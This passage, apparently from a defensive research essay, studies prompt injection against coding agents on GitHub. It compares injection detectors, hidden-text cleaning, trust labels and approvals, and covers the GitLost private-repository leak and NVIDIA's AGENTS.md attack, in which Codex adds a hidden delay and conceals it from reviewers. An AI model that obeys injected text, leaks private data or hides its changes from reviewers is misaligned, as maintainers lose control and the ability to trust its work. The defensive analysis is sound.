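In the extreme case, a forged text is identical to a legitimate one. Some projects use hidden markers to record a verdict, such as "VERDICT: APPROVE", for other software to act on. If an outsider copied one of these markers exactly, no scanner could tell the forgery from the original by reading it. More training wouldn't help, because the two differ only in who wrote them and whether that author had the authority to approve anything.

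Agents' rule files cause the same trouble. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested five detectors on 100 harmless rule files from public repositories and on 100 copies with an added instruction to use a malicious package. A judge built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, missed 20 of the malicious files, the fewest of the five. But it wrongly flagged 34 of the harmless files, because a rule file consists of instructions to an agent. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, wrongly flagged 5 but missed 46. A classifier from the company Protect AI missed all 100.

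Quotation is difficult for a related reason. A security report has to reproduce an attack to explain it, so a detector can mistake the report for an attack. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested detectors on 2,386 harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks. A simple classifier based on wording wrongly flagged 51.9% of them, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. These flags are not clearly errors when an agent will read the document, because a quoted attack can still work. But a project that withheld every such document would keep its agent from helping with security reports.

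The pasted log is an easier case because a crash log has little reason to contain instructions for an agent. A scanner that was told its input was a log could treat any instruction in it as suspicious. When Liu gave one classifier similar information, that its input was the output of a tool, its false alarms fell from 28.6% to 10.6% on one benchmark and from 85.6% to 4.4% on another. A GitHub comment has no field that marks which lines are a log, though a code block is a reasonable hint.

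### How much error rates vary with the text

The table shows the share of harmless text that scanners wrongly flagged in four studies. The first two rows come from Liu, who used 7,504 passages of ordinary text and the outputs of simulated tools for tasks such as banking and booking travel. The figures for web pages come from Chen and colleagues, who used copies of attacked pages without the injection.

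| Harmless text | Prompt Guard 2 | Other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| READMEs, emails and web pages | 0.1% | PIGuard, an open classifier: 9.4% |
| Outputs of simulated tools | 0.6% | PIGuard: 29.5% |
| Clean copies of attacked web pages | – | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge: 3.8–4.8%; GPT-6 Astra as judge: 13.8–15.1% |
| Rule files for coding agents | 5% | GPT-5 as judge: 34% |
| Security documents about attacks | 21.3% (smaller version) | Word-based classifier: 51.9% |

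Prompt Guard 2 almost never raises false alarms on ordinary prose, but it does so much more often on text about agents and attacks, which is common in the repositories of projects that use agents. None of the four studies used issue threads, so a maintainer can't tell her project's likely error rate from the table.

Text that isn't an instruction can set off false alarms. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an injection with full confidence. It also flagged 24.6% of README passages, mostly because of tables, badges and links. After Liu removed the markup, it flagged 5.6%. A project that plans to use a classifier should therefore probably remove markup from the text first.

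Detection rates depend just as much on the setting. Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless text, then counted the attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on a benchmark of emails, tables and code answers, but 2.1% on the simulated tools. Its training data included more than a thousand inputs from the first benchmark. The data also included, as short prompts, most of the attacks Liu used in a third test, but this gave PIGuard no advantage in finding them inside tool outputs.

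Horizon-Labs trained the best classifier on text that resembles what agents read. The classifier caught 82.2% of attacks in one set of tool outputs and 100% in another, with almost no false alarms at its normal setting. But it caught only 37.7% on the benchmark where PIGuard did best. Liu therefore advises operators to test a scanner on their own agent's inputs. In a repository, that means running the scanner on a few thousand old issues and comments before trusting its published score.

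### The base-rate sum

Attacks on GitHub are so rare that even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms. The census found one attack in 3.3 million items. Suppose a scanner catches every attack and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. For each attack, it would raise

3,300,000 × 0.001 = 3,300 false alarms.

For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only one item in 3.3 million.

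The attack rate was measured, but both figures for the scanner are illustrative and generous. If the scanner caught 80% of attacks, it would raise 4,125 false alarms for each one it caught. The false-alarm rate of 0.1% matches the best result in the table. At 4%, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 on web pages, it would raise 132,000 false alarms per attack.

The attack rate, however, is too low, because the census counted only hidden text. Nobody has measured how common visible attacks are, but if they were ten times as common as hidden ones, the 3,300 would fall to 300.

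It is also an average over all of GitHub, and attackers choose their targets. Nineteen of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Four hit Google's Gemini CLI project. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of those four attacks, in August 2026, was number 28,901. If a scanner had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the issues and pull requests up to that point, the project would have had about 29 false alarms, or seven for each known attack. Comments would add to that, but a large team could still handle the workload.

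In a small project that receives 1,000 posts a month, the same scanner raises only one false alarm a month, which is no burden. But at the average attack rate, a real attack would arrive about once every 275 years. The maintainer would learn to dismiss the alarms and would probably dismiss the real one too.

Overall accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest to attack an email assistant, in which fewer than 1% of submissions fully succeeded. A program that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every successful attack. Harmful text on GitHub is far rarer than successful submissions in the contest.

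The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) points out that if the system blocks the whole input, an alarm can amount to a denial of service. In the running example, the agent would then lose the maintainer's own sentence and 39 useful lines, even if the alarm were correct. Liu calculated that PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of one benchmark's tasks with no attacker present. Holding the text for review is less drastic, but a person has to review it.

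### When attackers adapt

GitHub Next objects to relying on content filtering in the long run because attackers keep rewording their text or wrapping it in harmless material, and maintainers must constantly decide how aggressively to filter before false positives make the system unusable. In one small example from the census, an attacker filed the same request twice in a repository, the second time with its characters obfuscated to get past filters.

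*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks tailored to them. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the twelve were detectors. An automated attack that revised its text using the detector's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A competition with more than 500 participants also produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors, and combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

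Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text, so adaptation makes false alarms worse too.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from tests of seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, on a small model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack had a rate of 41.8%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

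*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes more broadly that a detector with a 10% better score on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade. It suggests that lasting defences depend on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where the text came from. This supports keeping some kind of source label, even though a label based on the author gets the source of the pasted log wrong.

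### What an imperfect scanner is worth

These experiments show that a determined attacker can usually get through. They give less evidence about how many attackers would give up before succeeding. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. They still recommend detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a defence because detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Several attacks in the census were of that sort, openly labelled as a system override or an urgent update to the agent's instructions.

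Chen and colleagues found that injections that succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged reached success rates of up to 95.4% after an automated attacker revised them using the browser agent's responses. These attacks targeted agents rather than scanners, so the figures don't show how much a scanner would add. But if scanners behave similarly, they would help most against someone who posts a familiar attack once and doesn't revise it.

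Unlike these simulated attackers, an outsider on GitHub normally doesn't see the scanner's score, and each of his failed attempts stays public under his account. But many classifiers are free to download. If the project's workflow file names the one it uses, he can revise his text on his own computer until it passes, then post it once. The census showed that some attackers do read workflow files.

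The pasted log makes the attacker's task even harder, because he can't count on a maintainer to copy his logs repeatedly. His line has to pass the scanner and also look unremarkable to the maintainer if she notices it. A scanner is most useful here for flagging lines in a log that somebody should then read. A clean result is too weak to justify giving the text a higher trust label or the agent wider permissions.

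GitHub Next describes integrity filtering as an addition to the content filtering that coding agents already have.

### Removing hidden text

Cleaning avoids most of these difficulties because it makes the agent's copy of a post match what a person sees on the page, without trying to recognise attacks. A maintainer who checks the page has therefore checked what her agent will read. Cleaning is also fast. Nakibly and Babo searched about 4,300 items a second for hidden text on a single laptop-class machine, without calling a model.

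When they replayed the census's attacks with the HTML comments removed, no model obeyed. That result is weak evidence about injection in general, because the census included only attacks in hidden text. If projects removed HTML comments everywhere, attackers could write in visible text instead, as the outsider does if his line is in the visible part of the log. Removing comments doesn't change such a line.

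It also removes text that projects rely on. Besides the 43 attacks, the census found 2,238 harmless hidden messages to AI systems in issues, pull requests and comments, or 52 for every attack. For example, a project's agents post hidden messages on issues to claim them, and two agents could start the same job if they couldn't see those messages. Forty-three of the harmless messages are requests for an AI reviewer to write its reviews in Japanese.

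Nakibly and Babo found one platform that already strips every HTML comment before its agent reads a post, and they note that this disables all of a project's own markers. Filtering only what the model reads might do less damage, because ordinary scripts, rather than models, read 533 of the 1,519 coordination messages and could still read the raw text.

Invisible characters need similar care. Nearly all of those that Nakibly and Babo decoded in READMEs had an innocent purpose. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, and some emoji and flags depend on others. Only one README used them to write a message to AI systems, telling them to praise a particular contributor's commits. A program that deleted every invisible character would remove that message but also garble a good deal of ordinary writing. It would do better to delete only the types that can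 spell out text.

The cleaning program also has to leave code blocks untouched, because GitHub displays everything inside them. Otherwise, the agent will miss lines that the maintainer can see, possibly including the part of the log that explains the crash.

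## Labels that combine author, source and approval

A scanner gives the same result for a genuine approval marker and an exact forgery, and an author-based label is the same for a maintainer's own sentence and the log beneath it. Several proposals combine the author's identity with a record of where the words came from or who approved them. Most draw on information-flow control, the method on which GitHub's gateway is based, particularly its rules for labelling data derived from other data.

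### The lowest-source rule

Under the basic rule of information-flow control, derived data takes the lowest trust level among its sources. If a text z draws on sources x₁ to xₙ, then

trust(z) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ)).

On GitHub's scale, a comment that combines a maintainer's sentence (`approved`) with an outsider's log (`none`) would get `none`. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version in which the label is the set of people who could have written the data, and derived data gets the union of its sources' sets. The comment's label would then name both the maintainer and the outsider, and each operator could decide whether to accept that combination.

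Biba's 1977 report describes this rule as a "low-water mark" policy, alongside a ban on reading less trusted data. Under the policy, a process may read such data but drops to its level. The policy has no way to raise a level again. The Clark-Wilson model, which David Clark and David Wilson proposed in 1987 for commercial data such as accounts, does. It lets a certified procedure turn outside data into data that the business relies on, provided that, for any input, the procedure either produces a valid result or rejects the input.

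A program that checks order forms can meet that standard, because someone can define a valid order. Defining what makes a crash log safe for an AI agent to read is much harder. On GitHub, a maintainer who merges a pull request or approves an issue uses her own judgment in place of the certified procedure.

### Copying that nobody records

A system can apply the lowest-source rule only to sources it knows about. FIDES, the agent system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels the results of an agent's tools and carries those labels through the rest of the session. But the maintainer in the running example copies the log in her browser, outside any such system, and GitHub keeps no record of pastes. The only known source is labeled `approved`, so the rule gives the same wrong answer as the author-based label.

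FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted by default, so it is also vulnerable to the problem Willison identified with pasted text, though a developer can assign these messages other labels.

Copying by agents is easier to track, since the system that fetches text for an agent can log everything the agent read before posting. A platform could then give each agent's post the lowest integrity level of anything the agent read in that session. GitHub already has part of what this would require. According to GitHub Next, an agent may write only to a destination whose integrity is no higher than its own. But the gateway recalculates an item's level when the next agent requests it, so a trusted bot's summary of strangers' issues is still labeled `approved`.

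Storing the session's level alongside the post would fix that, but agents with a minimum of `approved` could no longer read the summaries. It also wouldn't cover text that the maintainer copied from an assistant on her laptop and pasted into GitHub herself.

### What happens to a long-lived file

Without endorsement, the lowest-source rule can only lower a file's trust level. Suppose one commit in fifty adds outside text to a file. The chance that the file is still fully trusted after n commits is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below a half after 35 commits and to 13% after 100. An agent that reads the file drops to the same level, and so does everything it writes afterwards. In an active project, an agent that can only read files labelled `approved` or higher would eventually have very little left to read.

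Labelling individual lines would slow this down. Git can identify the commit that last changed each line, though it doesn't record whether the committer copied the line from somewhere else. Line labels also don't help much once an agent has read the whole file. Costa and colleagues give a model's output the lowest trust level among all the messages and tool descriptions it received, because they can't trace precisely which of them influenced it. A model that read the log and ignored it would still produce untrusted output. They mention research by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, which can justify a higher level. Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, doesn't do this.

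Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that strict label policies have reduced the share of tasks agents complete by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They argue that this figure overstates the loss because the comparison allows the protected agent no human help, while the unprotected one can take any number of actions that a careful operator would want to approve first. When they counted those approvals, agents with even a basic label system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks.

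### How FIDES and CaMeL handle untrusted data

FIDES limits this drawback by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns data that would lower the session's trust level, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, for instance to attach the log to a message, without reading the contents. Before any action with consequences, a separate check confirms that the decision to take it came from trusted text.

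An agent that has to fix the crash needs to know what is in the log. It can open the variable, which lowers the session's level and may block later actions, or it can ask an isolated second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a policy can allow the agent to act on it even though the log is untrusted. The outsider might still cause a wrong answer to "Did the crash happen in the parser?", but he couldn't pass his own text to the agent. However, debugging usually takes more than a few such answers.

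With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a simpler agent under the same policies, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, both now old models.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. Kolluri and colleagues say its plan can't depend on what the tools return. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and as it runs, CaMeL labels inputs by their origin and checks each tool call against a policy. This suits a request such as "send today's crash logs to the security team" but works badly for debugging, where the next step depends on the log. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works, and the tested versions of CaMeL completed none of them.

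### Separate labels for parts of a comment

Applying the lowest-source rule to a whole comment throws out the maintainer's sentence along with the log. Labeling the two separately would avoid that. FIDES can already label each field of a tool's result, but GitHub delivers a comment's text as one field, so somebody would have to mark where the log begins and ends. The maintainer could do this with a code block, or a browser extension could record the source when she pastes the log.

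Both options depend on a sensible default. If unmarked text counts as the maintainer's own, a code block that someone forgot to mark brings back the original problem. But if every code block counts as outside text, an agent loses the commands that maintainers put there for it to run.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives quoted text no authority by default, even inside a message from the operator. The model should treat instructions as information if they appear in quotation marks, in common data formats such as JSON, or in special blocks for untrusted text. If a user pastes text without marking it, the model should try to infer where the passage begins and ends and treat it as quoted. In one example, a user pastes an article on productivity whose last line asks for a search of the user's email for "SSN". The model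 should help with the article, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention quoted text, so the rule probably still applies.

This is the right policy for the pasted log, but nothing outside the model enforces it. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully follow the document. The advice to ask for clarification also doesn't help an agent that runs overnight with nobody to answer.

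Under the policy, a GitHub comment that an agent fetches is a tool output, so it has no authority by default, even if a maintainer wrote it. The operator can delegate authority, even implicitly. For example, someone who asks for a new feature presumably wants the agent to follow the project's `AGENTS.md` file and relevant comments in the code. Authorship is then one of several clues about which instructions the operator would want the agent to follow.

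### Matching trusted posts against outsiders' posts

A project could also check for copied text. A program would split every outsider's post into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and store them. Whenever a trusted account posted something, the program would search the stored runs for matches. In the running example, it would link the maintainer's 40 lines to the outsider's issue, and a strict scanner could then examine those lines and skip her own sentence.

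The maintainer wouldn't have to do anything differently, and the same program would catch issues that bots repost word for word. The scanner would have far less text to misjudge than if it checked every trusted post. Its input would also include the fact that an outsider posted the passage first, which can't be determined from the wording.

Outside text can get past this check in several ways. An AI summary of the log might share no eight-word run with the original. The outsider could email the log or post it on a forum that the program doesn't index. He could also edit his issue after the maintainer copied it, so the program would have to keep the text as he first posted it.

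Coincidental matches, such as a maintainer's own log of the same crash, are a smaller problem. Scanning those lines does little harm, but automatically lowering their trust level would hide the maintainer's own log. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this scheme on GitHub.

The table applies the four schemes to the pasted log, for an agent with a minimum of `approved`.

| Scheme | Does the agent get the maintainer's sentence? | The 39 ordinary lines? | The hostile line? | What the system has to know |
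|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Who posted the comment |
| Lowest source | No | No | No | That she copied the log from the issue |
| Separate labels | Yes | No | No | Where the log begins and ends |
| Author label, plus a scan of matching passages | Yes | Yes, barring a false alarm | Only if the scanner misses it | What outsiders posted earlier |

Without the information in the last column, each of the other three schemes gives the same result as the author-based label. Of the four, only the scan can give the agent the useful lines of the log while withholding the hostile one, but a determined attacker can often get a line past a scanner.

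### Approval by label and by reaction

A maintainer can also leave the log where it is and approve the outsider's issue. GitHub's approval labels raise an issue or pull request to `approved`. Projects can also turn on a newer option that lets emoji reactions do this. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart raises the item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to `none`. These reactions count only if the person reacting is at the level `approved` or above. A disapproval overrides an endorsement.

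Disapproval is useful against laundering, in which a maintainer copies an outsider's hostile text into her own comment. Blocking the outsider does not affect the copy, but a colleague who spots the hostile line can give the comment a thumbs-down, which hides it from agents with a higher minimum trust level.

Endorsement by emoji seems riskier, because people already use emoji reactions for other purposes. A maintainer may put a heart on a bug report to thank a stranger for a clear log. If the project has switched the feature on, that heart also marks the issue as safe for agents. With a label called "safe-for-agent", she can at least see from the name what she is supposed to have considered.

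GitHub specifies who can endorse an item with a reaction but sets no similar condition for labels, and the gateway's rule depends on whether the item has the label. Outsiders normally can't add labels on GitHub, so automation is the more likely problem. GitHub Next gives "triaged" as an example of an approval label, and triage agents add labels as part of their job. Suppose a triage agent reads strangers' issues at the minimum level `none` and marks each one "triaged" when it finishes. If another agent's settings treat "triaged" as approval, the second agent can read every issue the first has sorted, without a person having looked at it. A project should therefore keep its approval labels separate from the ones its agents can apply.

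An approval may also cover more than the maintainer had in mind. Kolluri and colleagues compare endorsing data with approving single actions. Their agent Prudentia, built on FIDES, can ask its user to endorse an untrusted text before the agent reads it. In their example, a harmless email lists ten tasks. One endorsement lets the agent do all ten, which would otherwise need ten separate approvals. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

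If an eleventh item on that list were hostile, one careless endorsement would let it through with the other ten. Separate approvals would show the user the hostile action on its own, although by then she might be approving actions without reading them. The figures for Prudentia don't measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without an attacker and assumed that the human would agree.

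### Text edited after approval

An outsider can post a clean log in an issue, wait for a maintainer to approve it with the "safe-for-agent" label, and then edit the issue to add a hostile line. GitHub's published rules for the gateway don't mention edits. If the gateway checks only for the label, as the rules suggest, the next agent to read the issue receives the new text at the `approved` level.

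Merged commits don't have this weakness, because changing a commit creates a different one. Surprisingly, the pasted log doesn't have it either. The outsider's text gets the maintainer's label when she pastes it into her comment, but he can't edit that comment. With an approval label, he can still edit the text.

There are at least two simple fixes. An automated job could remove approval labels whenever somebody edits an issue. Or the system could store a fingerprint of the text at approval and ignore the label if the text no longer matches. The second is more reliable because it leaves no gap between the edit and the loss of approval.

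### Whether approvers check

An approval is evidence of a text's safety only if the approver looked for instructions to an agent and would probably have noticed them. Pasting a log is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the maintainer found the log useful.

Most of the relevant research is about people checking code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code than others but felt more confident that it was secure. This suggests that a developer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of her check, but readers look for different things in code than in the text of an issue. Another indirect hint is that only one of the projects targeted in the census had removed the hostile text, though maintainers of some of the others may have seen it and thought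 that closing the issue was enough.

Jha and colleagues also distinguish levels of autonomy by what a person still has to approve. At their fourth level above simple autocomplete, an agent plans, writes and submits a change by itself, and a person reviews only the result. By the time of that review, the agent has already read the log. The reviewer may catch a bad change, but we can infer little from her approval about the text the agent read.

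Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose that reviewers approve an explanation of an outsider's change instead of the outsider's code. The outsider's code, tests and conversations with their own agent serve only as evidence. An AI system condenses them into a package that explains the need, the design and the risks, and a person confirms it. If the project accepts the package, its own agent writes new code, which maintainers review separately, so the outsider's code is never a candidate for merging.

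This separates decisions that an ordinary merge combines, and a project could also ask separately whether the text is safe for agents. But the package is an AI summary of outside material, so under the lowest-source rule it remains untrusted until somebody confirms it. If a hostile line has survived as a plausible design requirement, the person confirming the package has to recognise it without its original wording. Zhang and Sun want claims in the package to keep a link to their sources, which would help that person check them. They present the workflow as a proposal, with a small trial on seven pull requests, and don't claim that it has reduced the work of review.

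### PerMIT's approval gate

PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, applies several of these ideas to an agent's long-term memory. It labels as trusted only what the user types and what somebody has confirmed at a gate, which shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. Everything else stays hidden from the main agent. A second model, which has no tools, can search and summarise the hidden material, but the system stores the summary as untrusted, so rewriting a text can't by itself raise its trust level.

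Confirmation applies to the exact text and to one tool. If the text changes, someone has to confirm it again. But the confirmation doesn't expire and isn't limited to one task, so the agent can later use the same text with the same tool for a different purpose.

Jiang and colleagues prove that hidden text can influence the agent only through what the gate displays, and they had a proof-checking program verify the core of the argument. Take two runs of the system that are identical except for the untrusted text in memory. If D stands for everything the gate displays, including the decisions, and B for everything the agent does, then

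D₁ = D₂ implies B₁ = B₂.

The proof assumes that the system labels sources correctly and that the display is faithful. It doesn't show that anyone makes good decisions at the approval gate. Jiang and colleagues state that "trusted" here refers to origin and authorisation rather than truth. The proof also starts from what the user types, so a log she pasted into her request would presumably pass as typed text.

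On a benchmark of memory attacks, up to 10% succeeded when the gatekeeper accepted everything. None succeeded when a language model was the gatekeeper, but some of these models also rejected useful material. With Kimi K2.5 as the main agent, a combined usefulness score fell from 90 with an ideal gatekeeper to 50 with one of the small models. Jiang and colleagues didn't test attackers who tailor their text to the gatekeeper.

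They accept that honest reviewers make mistakes, and they calculate what follows when users share memories. In the shared version, an item becomes available to everybody without further checks once N users have endorsed it. Suppose the attacker controls f of those users, and each honest reviewer notices a hostile item with a probability of at least q. In the simplest case, where nobody objects, the chance that the item gets through is at most

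(1 − q)^(N − f).

A second term covers items that somebody disputes and a panel of reviewers then clears. With the example settings, the total is at most 0.896% per attempt. An attacker who could make a hundred independent attempts at that rate would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.896% figure depends on assumed values of q, because nobody measured how often human reviewers catch hostile text.

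An approval label on GitHub relies on one maintainer (N = 1), who is assumed to be honest (f = 0), so a hostile issue gets through whenever she misses the injected instruction, with a probability of up to 1 − q. If she would miss it 30% of the time, requiring a second, independent approval would reduce the risk to 9%. But reviewers' errors are often correlated, which Jiang and colleagues found raises the risk. GitHub's website doesn't display HTML comments, for example, so two maintainers who read an issue there will both miss an instruction hidden in one. A second approval helps against hidden text only if one of them reads the raw version.

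## Accepting that some hostile text gets through and limiting the damage

Scanners and approvals both miss some hostile text, but an operator can still limit what her agent can do after reading it. One approach keeps author-based labels and accepts what they miss, on the grounds that attacks are rare and other safeguards limit the harm. The other gives repository text no authority, whoever wrote it, and fixes the agent's permissions before the agent reads any of it.

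### The safeguards behind GitHub's filter

GitHub's design is close to the first version. Automated jobs on GitHub normally run in one shared environment, where every program can read the stored access tokens. GitHub points out that an agent controlled by an attacker could search this environment for credentials and publish them in an issue or comment. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, and keeps the credentials outside it. A separate program adds the AI provider's key to the agent's requests, and the gateway holds the GitHub credentials. A firewall lets the agent connect only to listed internet domains.

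The agent also has read-only access to the repository and saves its proposed comments, labels and pull requests in a buffer. After it finishes, programs check the proposals against the developer's settings, which might allow only comments, or at most three pull requests per run. The programs also remove secrets and unwanted links. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a second AI agent examines the proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. A separate job with write permission carries out the proposals only if the second agent approves them.

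| Safeguard | What it prevents | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials kept outside the container | The agent reading and publishing them | Misuse of the access they give, through the gateway |
| List of permitted domains | Sending data to an attacker's own server | Publishing data on a permitted site, including GitHub |
| Read-only access and buffered proposals | Direct changes to the repository, floods of posts | One harmful post of a permitted kind |
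| Checks on the proposals | Recognisable secrets, links and malicious code | A misleading review, a subtly wrong change |
| Logs | Nothing in advance, though they help explain an attack | Whatever the agent did before someone read them |

Suppose the hostile line in the pasted log is a false claim that another component already checks the length of incoming data. The agent fixes the crash and, in the same pull request, removes a length check that now looks redundant. It has used no secret, contacted no unknown server and opened one pull request, which is its job. The second agent might notice the missing check, but it runs on the same model as the first, so a claim that misled one could well mislead the other.

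A misleading review is even harder to catch. If the hostile line leads a review agent to treat a flaw as harmless, the agent reports that the code looks fine, which is also the result of most honest reviews. GitHub acknowledges that an agent without access to secrets can still do harm, but its examples are spam and objectionable links, which a maintainer would notice right away.

These safeguards turn an attack on the code into a proposal that somebody has to accept. This helps, but it depends on the reviewer. Comments and labels lack this protection because the system normally posts them without human review.

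### GitLost and the agent's access

Levi's *GitLost* describes a July 2026 demonstration by the security company Noma against an agent running in GitHub Agentic Workflows. When somebody assigned an issue, the agent read its title and text and replied in a public comment. The agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. The test issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive, but one of its questions concerned a file in a private repository. The agent included the file's contents in its public reply. GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

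An outsider's issue should start at the level `none`, so it matters which filter setting applied. MCP.Directory's *GitLost* reproduces part of the demonstration's workflow file, which takes its minimum trust level from a variable that is set only when the job runs. The published file doesn't show that value, so the setting remains unclear.

GitLost is poor evidence about how well the author filter works, because even a minimum of `approved` might not have stopped the demonstration. The researchers ran it in their own repository, so they may have posted the issue from an account that the filter trusts. When an issue starts a job, GitHub's system can also pass its text directly to the agent after some cleaning, so the gateway may never have filtered it.

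The case is better evidence about access. The agent's GitHub credential was read-only, and the workflow allowed only comments as output. The agent could still leak private text because the credential covered a private repository and the comment was public. MCP.Directory notes that nothing in the configuration checked whether an allowed comment contained text from another repository. GitHub Next had already said that integrity filtering can't prevent such leaks.

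Several developers objected that the researchers had caused the problem themselves. The workflow file requested access only to its own repository, and the wider access came from a token that the researchers had created separately. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also treats the case as a misconfiguration. The criticism is fair but limited, and GitHub's documentation advises users to give an agent access to as few repositories as possible. MCP.Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that some real organisations probably have tokens like this, but it gives no count. *Security Architecture* states that GitHub's output checks don't protect against overly broad permissions.

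The same pattern had appeared a year earlier, in a May 2025 attack that Willison discusses in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. A public issue led an agent to reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server. Willison attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Isbarov and colleagues find the same combination in agents that run inside a project's automated jobs.

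Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. Labeling text by author reduces the agent's exposure to malicious instructions, but that exposure returns when a maintainer pastes an outsider's request into her own comment. If the agent's token covers only the public repository, the agent has no private data to leak, however the request reached it. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma's advice includes restricting both the agent's permissions and what it can publish. Neither measure would protect the length check, because removing it requires no private data.

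### When OpenAI accepted a risk

In 2025, OpenAI explicitly argued for accepting one kind of injection. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack on OpenAI's Codex through a project's AGENTS.md instruction file. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting.

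During the build, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md. Following the instructions in that file, Codex added a five-minute delay to the program, left the delay out of the pull request's description, and inserted a code comment instructing AI summarisers not to mention the delay.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July. OpenAI asked how much risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency (outside code that a project relies on and an attacker controls). It also asked whether the change would be visible in the diff, the changed lines a reviewer sees. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment because the attacker could already run code through the library.

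The argument is convincing for the delay itself. The program calls the library every time it runs, so the library could have waited five minutes without any help from Codex.

It is weaker when the agent can do something the library can't. Some libraries run only while a project is being built or tested, not in the finished product. Such a library could edit the source files during the build, but the attack would depend on Codex including those edits in its pull request. If the library injects instructions instead, Codex can fit the change to each project and write a description that hides it. If a maintainer merges the result, it stays in the code even after the project drops the library, and GitHub labels it `merged`. A careful reviewer could still see the change in the diff and stop it, though NVIDIA's reply to OpenAI raised the limits of reviewing diffs by hand.

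The argument also assumes that the attacker already controls code in the project, but an outsider who posts a log starts without that control. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the security company Novee studied coding agents in the vendors' own repositories and found attacks that could begin with a single GitHub issue. In OpenAI's case, an attacker's instructions could persist in a writable AGENTS.md file and affect later stages of the same workflow. OpenAI then separated the stages and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

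The attack took a different route from the one OpenAI analysed in 2025, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. But a decision to accept a risk applies only to the route someone analysed. To extend OpenAI's reasoning to the pasted log, an operator would have to show that the outsider could have caused the same harm without the agent, and an outsider usually couldn't.

### An expected-loss estimate

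When an attacker gains something new from the agent, the operator needs some estimate of what it could cost her. A simple one multiplies four quantities:

L = n × h × c × d

Here n is the number of items the agent reads in a year, h is the share that are hostile, c is the chance that the agent complies with a hostile item, and d is the damage from each successful attack.

Consider an agent that labels issues and reads 1,000 items a month. The census gives one hidden attack per 3.3 million items for h. For c, take the 19% of attacks that GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed when Nakibly and Babo replayed them, although the other four models obeyed none. If correcting the labels costs $50, an invented figure, the expected loss is

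12,000 × (1 ÷ 3,300,000) × 0.19 × $50 ≈ $0.03 a year.

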